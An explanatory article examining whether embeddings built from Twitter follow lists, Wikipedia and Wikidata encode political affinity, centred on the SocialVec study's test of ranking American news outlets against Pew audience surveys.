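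Das and Soni also grouped the countries by how many of their occupations leaned towards men, towards women or towards neither, and found that the groups roughly matched the Global North and Global South. But countries with more occupations in Wikidata have larger counts, so the division may partly reflect how much Wikidata records about each country. The groups also changed with the method. Israel was in the northern group with TransE and in the southern one with CompGCN, a neural-network method.

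### Why occupations carry gender but newspapers don't carry readers

Wikidata vectors can associate bankers with men because the same people's entries record both occupation and gender. In the averaging picture, the vector for "banker" is roughly the average of individual bankers' vectors plus a fixed shift. Each person's vector contains a small contribution from "male" or "female", and it comes from "male" for 96% of bankers and 10% of nurses. If everyone had ten statements, this would make the vectors for the two professions differ by about 0.086 of the gap between "male" and "female", in addition to any other differences.

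This amount is small, but it is visible because a profession's vector averages over thousands of people, so their birthplaces and schools largely cancel out. Fisher's measure also compares vectors only along the line from "female" to "male", which excludes most other differences. Cosine similarity between two newspapers has neither advantage, because each newspaper is a single entity and all of its statements affect the result.

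Wikidata also records a gender for about 90% of the people in it, according to figures that Kraft and Usbeck cite, so it has plenty of data linking gender to occupations. It records party membership much less often. Applying Fisher's measure to the line from the Republican Party to the Democratic Party might well still show that some professions lean one way. But the result would mostly reflect the careers of people whose party Wikidata records, chiefly politicians, and these may differ from the careers of the parties' voters.

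Newspapers are linked to parties less directly. Suppose a newspaper has ten statements, one of which names its owner, and the owner has ten statements, one of which names a party. The party then contributes a tenth of a tenth, or one hundredth, of the newspaper's vector. Even that contribution would reflect the owner's recorded affiliation, not the audience. Wikidata has no record of a newspaper's readers, and a shared owner, city or language can make two newspapers' vectors similar whatever their readers think. This is consistent with the poor ordering of news outlets that Lotan and Minkov got from Wikidata vectors.

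## How follow lists become vectors

Unlike Wikidata, a Twitter follow list shows which outlets, politicians and brands one person has chosen to hear from. Lotan and Minkov trained SocialVec on about 1.3 million of these lists, using skip-gram and treating each list as a sentence. Any political information in the embeddings must therefore come from which accounts the same people follow.

### From 1.3 million users to 201,247 accounts

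Lotan and Minkov started with 600 million tweets from 2015 and sampled users in the United States who had posted in English. In early 2020 they downloaded the list of accounts that each user followed. The lists held 1,236 million follow relations to 90.4 million different accounts, most of which had very few followers in the sample. Because a few lists provide little information about an account, SocialVec's entities include only the 201,247 accounts that at least 350 of the sampled users followed. Lotan and Minkov could match only 15.8% of these entities to an entry in Wikipedia or Wikidata, so SocialVec covers many people and brands that the factual sources may not. The extended 2023 paper uses the same sample of users.

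The average user followed 978 accounts, of which 228 were entities. Those entities become one context, and the program discards the user's identity. A follow list has no meaningful order, so Lotan and Minkov count every account on it as a neighbour of every other. If E(u) is the set of entities that user *u* follows, training tries to minimise

L = −(the sum over all users *u*, and over all ordered pairs of different accounts *a* and *b* in E(u), of log P(b | a)).

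For negative sampling, the program draws 20 random accounts for each true pair. It looks for neighbours up to 1,000 accounts away in the list. This window is far longer than most users' lists.

The program also randomly skips some occurrences of popular accounts. An account that a tenth of the users follow makes up about 0.04% of all list entries, and at Lotan and Minkov's setting the program uses about one in six of its occurrences. This saves time and hardly alters the PMI, because an account's co-occurrences shrink in the same proportion as its total.

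Long lists count for much more than short ones because a list of *n* accounts yields *n*(*n* − 1) pairs. Someone who follows 10 entities contributes 90 pairs, and someone who follows 228 contributes 51,756. In 2021 Lotan and Minkov excluded users who followed more than 1,000 accounts as unselective, but the vectors still mostly reflect the habits of people who follow many accounts.

### Clinton, Trump and Warren in two sources

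The choice of source can change which politicians appear similar, as a made-up example shows. Among 1,000 Twitter users, 200 follow Hillary Clinton, 200 follow Donald Trump and 100 follow Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator. Eighty follow both Clinton and Warren, and 10 follow both Clinton and Trump. Among 1,000 encyclopedia pages, 50 link to Clinton, 50 to Trump and 20 to Warren. Five link to both Clinton and Warren, and 25 link to both Clinton and Trump because many pages cover the 2016 election.

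| Source | Pair | Expected by chance | Observed | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 users | Clinton and Warren | 200 × 100 / 1,000 = 20 | 80 | log 4 = 1.39 |
| 1,000 users | Clinton and Trump | 200 × 200 / 1,000 = 40 | 10 | log 0.25 = −1.39 |
| 1,000 pages | Clinton and Trump | 50 × 50 / 1,000 = 2.5 | 25 | log 10 = 2.30 |
| 1,000 pages | Clinton and Warren | 50 × 20 / 1,000 = 1 | 5 | log 5 = 1.61 |

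Clinton is tied more closely to Warren than to Trump in the follow lists, but more closely to Trump in the encyclopedia. The difference doesn't come from a change in anyone's politics or an error in either source. The encyclopedia's pages still link Clinton to Warren more often than expected by chance, but they link Clinton to Trump even more often.

Cosine similarity compares two accounts' whole patterns of PMI with everything else in the data, as far as 100 numbers can capture them. Suppose the only other accounts were MSNBC and Fox News, and that Clinton's PMI with them was 1 and −1, Warren's was 1.2 and −0.8, and Trump's was −1 and 1. The cosine similarity would be 0.98 between Clinton and Warren, and −1 between Clinton and Trump.

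The real vectors are much like the example. In SocialVec, Warren is the nearest entity to Clinton, and none of the five nearest is a Republican. In Wikipedia2Vec, the five nearest include Trump and the article on the 2016 election.

### How far people follow their own side

SocialVec can separate the parties only if people tend to follow accounts that share their politics. Lotan and Minkov cite *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?* (Eady, Nagler and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that they do, but the study supports this much better for politicians than for news outlets. It linked a representative survey of Americans to the public Twitter accounts of 1,496 respondents, who followed 642,345 accounts between them. More than a third followed no media accounts. Among the rest, the ideological distributions of the media accounts followed by people at opposite ends of the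 political spectrum overlapped by 51%.

CSMaP's *How Many People Live in Echo Chambers on Social Media?* (2020), a summary from the researchers' own centre at New York University, gives more detail. It divides respondents into fifths by their self-reported politics. The most liberal fifth mostly followed politicians to the left of Clinton, and the most conservative fifth mostly followed politicians to the right of Trump. All five groups followed media accounts on both sides of the New York Times. About half of the media accounts that the most conservative fifth followed were at least as far right as Fox News, while the most liberal fifth followed almost none that far right. Conservatives were somewhat more likely to follow media from the other side. 22% of them followed media accounts as far left as MSNBC, while 16% of the most liberal fifth followed any as far right as Fox News.

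The method can still work with an overlap of 51%, because it only needs an outlet's followers to lean to one side. Suppose only liberals follow Clinton, only conservatives follow Trump, and liberals are twice as likely as conservatives to follow a certain newspaper. If people otherwise choose independently, the newspaper's PMI with Clinton will exceed its PMI with Trump by log 2, or 0.69. For a newspaper equally popular with both camps, the difference will be zero. The overlap therefore produces a graded scale, which a ranking needs. But it should also put many mainstream outlets close together in the middle, where small errors can change their order.

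Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, found much stronger sorting. They tracked about 1.4 million users and 2,624 accounts of national politicians, pundits and news organisations. Users they classed as liberal or conservative followed their own side's accounts about 90% of the time and the other side's about 10%.

Two of their choices raise this figure. They left out moderate accounts, which made up about 35% of the political accounts that liberals followed and about 20% of those that conservatives followed. With moderates included, only about 58% of the political accounts that liberals followed were liberal, and about 71% of those that conservatives followed were conservative. They also inferred each user's ideology from the accounts the user followed, so anyone who followed mostly conservatives was likely to be classed as a conservative.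 Eady and colleagues used a sample about a thousandth the size, but they asked people about their politics, so their study is the better test of the assumption behind SocialVec.

In the larger study, Wojcieszak and colleagues found that 59.6% of users followed none of the political accounts, while 70.7% followed at least one of 1,000 celebrities. People who ignore politics still affect the political vectors. If 1,500 of them join the 1,000 users in the example, 60% of the sample follows no politicians. The number of people expected by chance to follow both Clinton and Warren is now 8, and the number expected to follow both Clinton and Trump is 16. The PMI rises from 1.39 to 2.30 for Clinton and Warren, and from −1.39 to −0.47 for Clinton and Trump. Both increase by log 2.5, or 0.92, so the gap between them stays the same.

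If 20 people had followed both Clinton and Trump instead of 10, that pair's PMI would be positive. Opponents can share more followers than chance predicts just because both appeal to people who care about politics. SocialVec should therefore place politicians of both parties closer to one another than to most athletes or singers, so finding the party divide requires comparing an account's similarity to each side.

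A follow list also depends on what the platform and other users show a person. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (Chen, Pacheco and colleagues, 2020) ran 15 automated accounts from July to December 2019. All of them acted at random under the same rules and differed only in where they started. Each began by following one of five news sources, from The Nation on the left to Breitbart News on the right, plus ten accounts chosen at random from that source's followers and the accounts it followed. After five months, most of the bots were surrounded by accounts that shared their first source's politics. One that had started from the Wall Street Journal ended up among mostly liberal accounts after it happened to follow CNN.

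The bots had no political preferences, so partisan follow lists can arise without partisan choices. It is hard to tell how much this matters for people, because there were only three bots per source and their starting lists came from each source's own neighbourhood. The result is still a reason not to treat every follow as a statement of belief, though it doesn't make the SocialVec vectors a less accurate measure of which accounts share followers.

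### Other vectors from follows, reposts and links

Political scientists were estimating ideology from follows well before SocialVec. Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, gave every user and every politician a position on a single scale. The model sets the probability that user *i* follows politician *j* at

σ(popularity of *j* + political interest of *i* − γ × (position of *i* − position of *j*)²),

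where σ is the logistic function from skip-gram and γ controls how much distance matters. If popularity and interest add up to 0 and γ is 1, a user follows a politician at the same position with probability 0.5 and one who is two units away with probability 0.02. Ecormier-Nocca and Sauger give the reasons for this penalty: an opponent's messages are uncomfortable to read, and attention is scarce.

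*Ideology Detection for Twitter Users with Heterogeneous Types of Links* (2016) notes that such positions, known as ideal points, can be regarded as embeddings. An ideal point on one scale is a vector with a single number. Barberá's model has a separate term for interest in politics, while SocialVec mixes that interest in with everything else. But SocialVec doesn't require a list of politicians chosen in advance, and its 100 numbers can also reflect tastes in sport or music. *Who Leads?*, a study of Congress and the public, uses follows more crudely, counting people as Republican supporters if they follow at least three Republican members of Congress and no Democratic ones.

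Reposts are a stronger sign of agreement than follows. Wojcieszak and colleagues found that users shared about 13 posts from their own side for each one from the other side, and they often added a negative comment to the latter. Monti, Manco and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Ideological Embeddings from Information Cascades*, used reposts to give each user an interest and a leaning on each of several topics. A leaning is a number from 0 to 1. If two users have leanings *p* and *q* on a topic, the probability that they are on the same side is

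*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

For leanings of 0.9 and 0.8 this is 0.74, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.18. The model multiplies this by the user's interest in the topic and by the topic's share of the post, then adds the results across topics to get the probability of a repost. Each number in the vector therefore has a known meaning, unlike the numbers in SocialVec. The extra dimensions also show similarities that a single scale would miss. In Reddit data, the forum for Bernie Sanders's supporters was closer to the Republican forums than to Clinton's on the subject of her private email server. On the economy, Clinton's forum was closer to the Republican one than to Sanders's.

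Shared web links carry political information too. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommender on the links that nearly 40,000 French Twitter users had posted. The recommender used a table of how often each user had linked to each website. It gave every user and every website a vector of 12 numbers, so that the dot product of a user's vector and a website's was close to the count in the table. It had no political data, yet one dimension identified left-wing users and another identified right-wing users. None of the dimensions was closely related to age or gender.

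The researchers had estimated the users' politics from whom they followed, so two different kinds of behaviour led to similar results. The finding that left and right occupy separate dimensions may be partly due to the method, which allows no negative numbers and so can't place the two camps on opposite sides of zero. All the users followed French politicians, and people less interested in politics might not divide so clearly.

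### Bluesky, X and the limits of the data

Links have an advantage over follow lists because people share them on every platform. *News Sharing on Social Media* uses them to put news outlets, politicians and the public on one scale across platforms. A follow list belongs to a single platform, whose mix of users affects the vectors. Bluesky, a network similar to Twitter, is the clearest recent example. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) estimated the politics of active users from the news sites they linked to, and found that about 75% leaned left, 18% were in the centre and 7% leaned right.

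Such a mix would distort the PMIs even if everyone followed accounts as they do on Twitter. Suppose two outlets have followers in only one camp, and members of that camp follow each outlet independently of the other. If the camp makes up a share *s* of all users, the outlets have 1/*s* times as many followers in common as expected by chance. With the Bluesky proportions, the PMI of two left-wing outlets would be log(1/0.746), or 0.29, and that of two right-wing outlets would be log(1/0.072), or 2.63. Conservative accounts would form a tight cluster, while liberal accounts would be only weakly associated with one another.

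Twitter was never that lopsided, but Knight Foundation (2019) found that the centre left was by far its largest political segment, with the extreme right a distant second. The SocialVec sample is further skewed because it includes only people who posted in 2015, which excludes those who joined later and those who read without posting.

Other recent work on Bluesky supplies parts of what a new SocialVec would need. *PolitiSky24* (2025) labels users by their stance on the main candidates in the 2024 presidential election and includes their network connections, so researchers could use it to test how well follows predict stances. *Who Leads in the Shadows?* (2025) maps the 15,015 follow relations among 219 accounts of Democrats in Congress. The accounts cluster strongly by whether their owners serve in the House or the Senate. Much of who follows whom within one party therefore depends on chamber,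 and vectors built from these follows would probably reflect chamber at least as much as ideology.

The SocialVec lists date from early 2020, and Twitter has changed a lot since Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and renamed it X. Who people follow is also a weaker guide to what they see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined users' feeds from February 2023. In the feed that Twitter ranked by engagement, participants saw about 3,900 accounts they didn't follow and 3,400 they did. Left-leaning accounts appeared less often than the participants' follows would predict, and right-leaning ones more often.

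*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that during the 2024 presidential campaign, X mostly recommended like-minded users to left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts. If people follow the recommended accounts, new follow lists will partly reflect the recommender's output. A new SocialVec model trained on those lists might then separate the parties more sharply than the old one, even if people's beliefs had not changed.

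Building one would be difficult in any case. Lotan and Minkov downloaded their lists through Twitter's data interface, but Twitter ended free research access to it in 2023. Faverjon and colleagues, whose French data dates back to 2019, call data access one of the major hurdles in platform research.

Newer follow lists would still describe an outlet's audience, not its content. If a newspaper's editorials moved to the right and its followers stayed, its SocialVec vector would not change. By contrast, X's code can now use the company's AI model, Grok, to label every post as left, right or neutral, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026). A comment in the code describes the label as "used only for metrics tracking", and the audit found nothing in the released code that uses it to rank posts. These labels depend on what an outlet publishes, so an outlet could get mostly neutral labels and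 still have followers who are nearly all Republicans.

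## The test on American news outlets

Lotan and Minkov tested the three sets of vectors by ranking American news outlets from left to right with each. They published the results in 2021 and repeated the same figures in a journal article, *Social world knowledge* (2023), which also lists the nearest neighbours of Hillary Clinton and several other entities. SocialVec's ranking was close to Pew Research Center's survey results, but the rankings from Wikipedia and Wikidata were not. The gap is too large to be chance, but the test is weaker evidence that the Wikipedia and Wikidata vectors contain no political information.

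### A score from two presidents

The score needs no labelled outlets. It uses two anchors, Barack Obama for the Democrats and Donald Trump for the Republicans, whose Twitter accounts had the most and fourth most followers in 2020. An outlet's score is the difference between two cosine similarities:

score(outlet) = cos(Trump, outlet) − cos(Obama, outlet)

An outlet with a similarity of 0.5 to Trump and 0.3 to Obama scores 0.2, and if the two similarities are swapped, it scores −0.2. Lotan and Minkov ranked the outlets by score and compared the ranking with Pew's. They also predicted that outlets with positive scores lean Republican and those with negative scores lean Democratic.

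Predicting whether an outlet leans left or right requires more of the vectors than ranking outlets does. The scores must put the outlets in the right order, and zero must also fall between the left-leaning and right-leaning ones, which the formula doesn't guarantee. If every outlet were slightly closer to Trump than to Obama, the ranking could be perfect, but every left-leaning outlet would be labeled right-leaning.

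### Pew's ranking of audiences

The earlier benchmark, Pew Research Center's *Political Polarization and Media Habits* (2014), covered 36 outlets, and Lotan and Minkov found Twitter accounts for 31 of them. The later one, *U.S. Media Polarization and the 2020 Election* (2020), covered 30 outlets, all with Twitter accounts. For it, Jurkowitz, Mitchell and colleagues asked 12,043 American adults in October and November 2019 which outlets they had heard of, which they trusted or distrusted, and where they had got political news in the past week.

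Lotan and Minkov write that both polls classified audiences with ten questions on issues such as immigration and homosexuality. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about Fox News in 2020* describes a different method for the later poll, which placed each audience on a scale using people's self-reported party and ideology. Fox News's audience was to the right of the average adult, but the audiences of the Daily Caller, Breitbart News, and the radio shows of Sean Hannity and Rush Limbaugh were further right. Fox's audience was closer to the middle because 23% of Democrats had got political news from Fox in the past week, compared with about 1% for either radio show.

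Pew ranked outlets by the politics of their audiences, not by what they publish, how they describe themselves or what their editorial boards think. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the survey, its director of journalism research, Amy Mitchell, calls this "a crucial point to understand". The Wall Street Journal, for example, has a conservative editorial page, but Pew counted its audience as mixed because 31% were liberal Democrats and 24% were conservative Republicans. An encyclopedia-based vector that accurately reflected the editorial page would place the Journal further right than Pew did.

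SocialVec has an advantage here because a list of followers is also a kind of audience, so the test compares one measure of partisan affinity with another. Both measures count people who dislike the outlet. Jurkowitz and colleagues found that 24% of Republicans had got political news from CNN in the past week, and 39% of those distrusted it. Despite its advantage, SocialVec could have failed the test, because it had no party labels and its Twitter users are not representative of the adults Pew surveyed.

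The mismatch between audience and content probably can't explain the whole failure of the factual vectors, though. When there are no ties, Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (the sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of outlets. Take a perfect ranking of 28 outlets and move one of them ten places, so that ten others shift by one place each. The sum of squared differences is 100 + 10 = 110, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.97. A few cases like the Wall Street Journal would hardly show. For Wikipedia's vectors to order outlets well by content and still do badly here, the order by content would have to differ from the order by audience almost everywhere.

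### SocialVec's lead

The table gives the results for both surveys, with the number of outlets behind each correlation in brackets.

| Measure | Survey | SocialVec | Wikipedia2Vec | Wikidata vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 2014 | 0.82 (31) | 0.36 (28) | −0.40 (23) |
| Spearman correlation | 2019 | 0.85 (30) | 0.28 (28) | −0.32 (23) |
| Left or right correct, all outlets | 2014 | 94% | 55% | 32% |
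| Left or right correct, all outlets | 2019 | 97% | 60% | 27% |
| Left or right correct, 22 shared outlets | 2014 | 95% | 55% | 27% |
| Left or right correct, 22 shared outlets | 2019 | 95% | 50% | 23% |

The formula for Spearman correlation also converts these figures into a typical error in rank (the square root of the average squared difference). For the 2019 survey, this error was about 5 places out of 30 for SocialVec and about 10 out of 28 for Wikipedia2Vec, where a random order would be off by about 11. Part of SocialVec's error may be harmless, because Lotan and Minkov note that some outlets have nearly equal scores, and swapping two of those lowers the correlation as much as swapping two neighbours with very different scores.

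SocialVec's few left-or-right errors were on the accounts with the fewest followers in the sample. When Lotan and Minkov dropped accounts followed by fewer than 5,000 users, about 0.4% of the sample, it made no errors on the outlets that were in both polls. They chose that cutoff after seeing the errors, so this result is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the fact that skip-gram learns more accurate vectors for items that occur often.

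The second survey is only partly a new test, because the vectors were the same both times and, according to Pew Research Center, 20 of its 30 outlets had also been in the earlier survey. The match with the 2014 survey is still a little surprising, since Lotan and Minkov collected their follow lists about six years later. Jurkowitz and colleagues found that Republicans had come to distrust many outlets more in the meantime, but this apparently did not change the order of the audiences much.

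### What 28 and 23 outlets can show

With so few outlets, chance could have a large effect on the correlations. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, a correlation must be at least 0.38 from zero to be significant at the 5% level with 28 outlets, and at least 0.42 with 23. The four correlations for the factual vectors were 0.36, 0.28, −0.40 and −0.32, and none reaches the threshold for its number of outlets, though 0.36 would be significant in a one-sided test for a positive correlation. Wikipedia2Vec may order the outlets weakly or not at all, and the negative sign for Wikidata may be due to chance.

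SocialVec's lead over Wikipedia2Vec is much more certain. For the 2019 survey, a similar calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.71 to 0.93 for SocialVec and −0.10 to 0.59 for Wikipedia2Vec. These ranges treat the outlets as a random sample, but Pew picked them for their audience size and type of platform. Even so, the ranges don't overlap, and only a very unusual choice of outlets would close the gap.

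The left-or-right accuracies for "all outlets" also don't fit the printed numbers of outlets. Wikipedia2Vec's 55% is impossible with 28 outlets, where 15 correct answers would give 54% and 16 would give 57%, but it fits 17 out of 31. Its 60% fits 18 out of 30, and the two Wikidata figures fit 10 out of 31 and 8 out of 30. Lotan and Minkov therefore seem to have divided by all the outlets in each survey, including those that had no vector.

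Counting the missing outlets as errors doesn't explain the figures either. For the 2014 survey, Wikidata's 27% on the shared outlets is 6 out of 22. Only one more outlet had a Wikidata vector, so at most 7 outlets with vectors could be correct, but 32% of 31 requires 10. At least three outlets without a vector must have counted as correct, perhaps because the program gave them a default answer. The journal version repeats the earlier version's figures without explaining them.

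The SocialVec figures are also slightly inconsistent. The text reports a single mistake in each survey, but 94% accuracy on 31 outlets means two mistakes in 2014.

The figures for the 22 shared outlets avoid these problems and are fairer, because every method is tested on the same outlets. SocialVec classified 21 of the 22 correctly in both surveys. Wikipedia2Vec got 12 and 11 right, about what random guessing would give, and the Wikidata vectors got 6 and 5. The paper gives no correlations for the shared outlets, so its ranking comparisons use partly different outlets for each method.

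In the 2019 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to have used 23 of the 30 outlets in the past week, Republicans were more likely to have used six, and the New York Post was tied. Answering "left" for every outlet would therefore have been right about 77% of the time, without using any vectors. That is well above the accuracy of both factual sources, and it makes SocialVec's 97% a little less impressive than it looks beside the 50% expected from tossing a coin. SocialVec's correlation is better evidence of its ability, because giving every outlet the same answer produces no ranking.

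### Everything that separates Trump from Obama

Wikidata's left-or-right results are worse than random guessing would be likely to produce. Coin tosses for 22 outlets would get five or fewer right less than 1% of the time. A simple explanation is that nearly all the outlets had positive scores. If the 22 shared outlets had roughly the same mix as the full list, calling them all Republican would be right about a fifth to a quarter of the time, close to Wikidata's 23% and 27%.

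Such a lopsided result is easy to get from a score with two anchors. If *t*, *o* and *n* are the vectors for Trump, Obama and a news outlet, each scaled to length 1, then cosine similarity is just the dot product, and

score = *n*·*t* − *n*·*o* = *n*·(*t* − *o*).

The score measures how far the outlet's vector points along the line from Obama to Trump. The two men differ in career as well as party. Trump was a property developer and hosted a television show on NBC, while Obama was a lawyer and a senator. Anything in an outlet's vector that relates to business or television can therefore raise its score. If news outlets generally have more in common with a television host than with a lawyer, they will all score higher, whatever their politics.

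A shift that is the same for every outlet can't change the ranking, so it doesn't explain Wikidata's negative correlations. A shift that varies between outlets could. Suppose one direction in the vectors stands for party, with Republicans positive, and another stands for television, and that *t* − *o* is 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second. A left-leaning television network at −0.5 for party and 0.8 for television scores

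0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.38.

A right-leaning newspaper at 0.5 for party and 0.1 for television scores

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16.

The network ends up to the right of the newspaper, although the vectors have both outlets' politics correct.

Lotan and Minkov don't examine this hypothesis about the Wikidata vectors. It is somewhat plausible because a person's party is only one of many statements that shape a Wikidata vector, so the line from Obama to Trump should mostly reflect other things. But Fox News is also a television network, which counts against the hypothesis. The negative correlations are also within the range of chance, so there may be nothing to explain.

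Wikipedia's vectors could have a similar problem for another reason. Pew's Q&A describes CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post as frequent targets of Trump's criticism. If Wikipedia's articles on these outlets cover his attacks, his name will appear near theirs, and links will connect their articles to his. Wikipedia2Vec would then move the three outlets, whose audiences lean left, towards the Republican anchor. This is also untested, but it follows from how the program learns, which doesn't distinguish an attack from an endorsement.

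Fisher and colleagues had the same kind of problem when they compared Barack and Michelle Obama to look for gender bias, because two people differ in too many ways to represent two groups. One remedy is to average many politicians from each party. If their personal differences are unrelated to party and to one another, averaging 25 Democrats and 25 Republicans preserves the difference between the parties and shrinks the personal differences to about a fifth of their size for a single pair. Averaging won't remove other differences between the two parties' politicians, such as the regions they come from, but it would make one politician's television career matter much less.

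A quicker check would be to repeat the test with other pairs, such as Hillary Clinton and Mitt Romney. If Wikidata's correlation jumped from negative to positive depending on the pair, the choice of anchors would largely explain its poor result. If the correlation stayed near zero for dozens of pairs, that explanation would be much less likely. Lotan and Minkov report results for just one pair, so their test can't show whether the embeddings lack political information or the method fails to detect it.

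The same objection applies to SocialVec in principle. Obama had the most popular account on Twitter, and many of his followers presumably had little interest in politics, while Trump was the sitting president, whom opponents and journalists had reason to follow. The score still worked, so the line from one account to the other in SocialVec must be largely partisan, at least among news outlets.

### Clinton's neighbours in three sources

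The neighbour lists avoid the two-anchor problem because they only need one entity. These are the five nearest to Hillary Clinton by cosine similarity:

| Vectors | Five nearest entities, closest first |
|---|---|
| SocialVec | Elizabeth Warren, Michelle Obama, Planned Parenthood, Jim Acosta, Cory Booker |
| Wikipedia2Vec | the 2016 US presidential election, Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Donald Trump, John Kerry |
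| Wikidata vectors | Barack Obama, John Quincy Adams, John Kerry, Bill Clinton, the office of US Secretary of State |

Lotan and Minkov point out that all five SocialVec neighbours belong to the Democratic camp. The most informative are Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions and other health care, and Jim Acosta, then a CNN journalist. Neither has held or run for office, so they probably share little with Clinton except supporters. SocialVec evidently relates politicians to organisations and journalists by their politics, which it must do to rank news outlets.

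Wikipedia2Vec's list consists mostly of people and events from presidential politics. Lotan and Minkov say it fails to capture political affinity, and they single out Trump's presence. That seems too harsh, since the other three people on the list are Democrats. The list seems to reflect both party and topic, and Trump probably appears because he was Clinton's opponent in the 2016 election.

The Wikidata list has no modern Republicans on it. By this measure the Wikidata vectors separate the parties better than Wikipedia's do, yet they came last in the ranking of outlets. But party may not be the main reason these names are on the list. Lotan and Minkov suggest that John Quincy Adams, who became president in 1825, is there because Clinton ran for president. Adams and Clinton were also both senators and then secretaries of state, as was Kerry, and Clinton's fifth neighbour is the office of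 secretary of state itself. Under either explanation, the vectors can place people close together because they held or sought the same positions, even two centuries apart.

The lists for other entities show the same patterns more clearly. Pfizer's nearest neighbours in SocialVec and Wikipedia2Vec are mostly drug companies. In the Wikidata vectors they are Merck, Johnson & Johnson, the insurer American International Group, Cisco Systems and Bank of America. Lotan and Minkov interpret this as a bias towards similarity of function. The companies may also be close because all six have at some time been in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, the sort of fact that Wikidata records. Princeton University's nearest neighbours in SocialVec are other prestigious universities, starting with Columbia and Yale, while in Wikipedia2Vec they are the town of Princeton,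 a list of Princeton people and Nassau Hall, a university building.

This probably affects newspapers more than politicians. If a university's nearest neighbours in Wikipedia are its town and its buildings, a newspaper's may well be its city, its owner and its best-known editors. These need not be close to other outlets with the same readers. A ranking would then depend on small differences in each outlet's distance from two presidents who are both far away.

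Five neighbours of one politician are only an illustration, and Lotan and Minkov chose the examples themselves. They note that no human-judged benchmarks exist for this kind of similarity between entities, so they rely mainly on practical tests like the one with news outlets.

### A newer list of outlets

A repeat of the test could use a newer survey by Pew Research Center (2025), which again asked Americans which of 30 major news sources they use and trust. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to use and trust many of them. Some of the outlets, such as Axios, The Atlantic and Forbes, were not in the 2019 survey. Pew again chose outlets without regard to their audiences' politics and again ended up with more left-leaning than right-leaning audiences, so always answering "left" would remain a hard baseline for the factual vectors to beat.

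The new outlets would be the most useful part of a new test, because nobody could have adjusted the score to fit them. The existing SocialVec vectors could be tested on them immediately, but a poor result would be ambiguous because an outlet's audience may have changed since 2020. For the factual sources, a fresh download of Wikipedia and newly trained Wikidata vectors would rule out outdated data as the cause of a poor result. A test that used several pairs of anchors, and the same outlets for every method, could show how much of the factual vectors' poor performance comes from their sources and how much from comparing everything with Trump and Obama.

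## Whether the political information is absent or only hard to read

Lotan and Minkov concluded from their test on news outlets that vectors from factual sources do not reflect political affinity. But cosine similarity combines every number in a vector, so differences in city, trade or ownership can hide a weak political signal. A classifier trained on labelled examples can use only the political part of a vector.

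### Opponents as nearest neighbours

Suppose four newspapers have vectors of three numbers. The first two depend on the paper's city and the third on its politics.

| Newspaper | Vector |
|---|---|
| Liberal, New York | (1, 0, 0.1) |
| Conservative, New York | (1, 0, −0.1) |
| Liberal, Dallas | (0, 1, 0.1) |
| Conservative, Dallas | (0, 1, −0.1) |

The dot product of the two New York papers is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and each has a squared length of 1.01, so their cosine similarity is 0.98. The cosine similarity of the two liberal papers is 0.01. Every paper's nearest neighbour is therefore the paper with the opposite politics in the same city, and anyone who checked only the nearest neighbours would think the vectors contained no political information.

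Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function, σ. With weights of 0, 0 and 30 and a constant of 0, both liberal papers have a σ(3) = 0.95 probability of being liberal, and both conservative papers have a σ(−3) = 0.05 probability. Training finds weights like these by comparing predictions with labels and adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. The weights for the cities stay at zero because each city has one paper of each kind, so knowing the city doesn't help predict a paper's politics.

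In real vectors, the political difference won't be confined to a single number. Rotating all the vectors spreads it over many numbers, but rotating the classifier's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions. The classifier needs only a consistent direction, however small the differences along it.

The score from two presidents is also a weighted sum, but its weights come only from Trump's and Obama's vectors. A classifier trained on hundreds of labelled outlets would get its weights from what the outlets on each side have in common, and its constant term could move the dividing line away from zero.

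With 100 numbers per vector, a weighted sum and a constant can almost always split 101 items into any two groups, even randomly chosen ones. A classifier trained on Pew's 30 outlets would therefore label all 30 correctly whether or not the vectors contained political information. Only its accuracy on outlets left out of the training would be evidence that they did, and 30 outlets are too few for a convincing test.

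### Political directions in tweets and Reddit comments

In *Studying Political Bias via Word Embeddings*, Gordon, Babaeianjelodar and Matthews (2020) looked for a political direction without training a classifier on party labels. They adapted a method for measuring gender bias. The original method takes pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracts each pair's midpoint from both words' vectors, and finds the main direction shared by the resulting differences. The cosine between this direction and another word's vector, such as that of an occupation, then measures how far that word leans toward one gender.

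Few words are Republican or Democratic by definition, so Gordon and colleagues had to choose their own pairs. They collected tweets from 576 accounts of presidential candidates and members of Congress. From the words each party used most, they chose 20 pairs that politicians use for the same or parallel things, such as "invasion" and "immigration", "hoax" and "investigation", and "fox" and "cnn". They trained separate vectors of 100 numbers each on the tweets of different groups of politicians.

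In the vectors from Republican tweets, the words closest to "immigrant" included "aliens", "arrested" and "murder". In the vectors from Democratic tweets, they included "refugees", "undocumented" and "indefinitely". This difference in tone is clear without using a political direction in the vector space.

The results that depend on the direction are less convincing. Gordon and colleagues found more political bias in the presidential candidates' tweets than in those of other politicians in the same party. The Republican candidates, who included Trump, scored highest by far, at 0.97. But the candidates also had the fewest tweets in each party. The Republican candidates had 3,821, compared with 363,772 for Republicans in the House. If the score is an average cosine, as in the gender method, then 0.97 means that nearly every word's vector lies almost exactly along one line. That is hard to believe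 as a measure of anyone's politics, but it might be expected if the vectors had too little training data to move apart.

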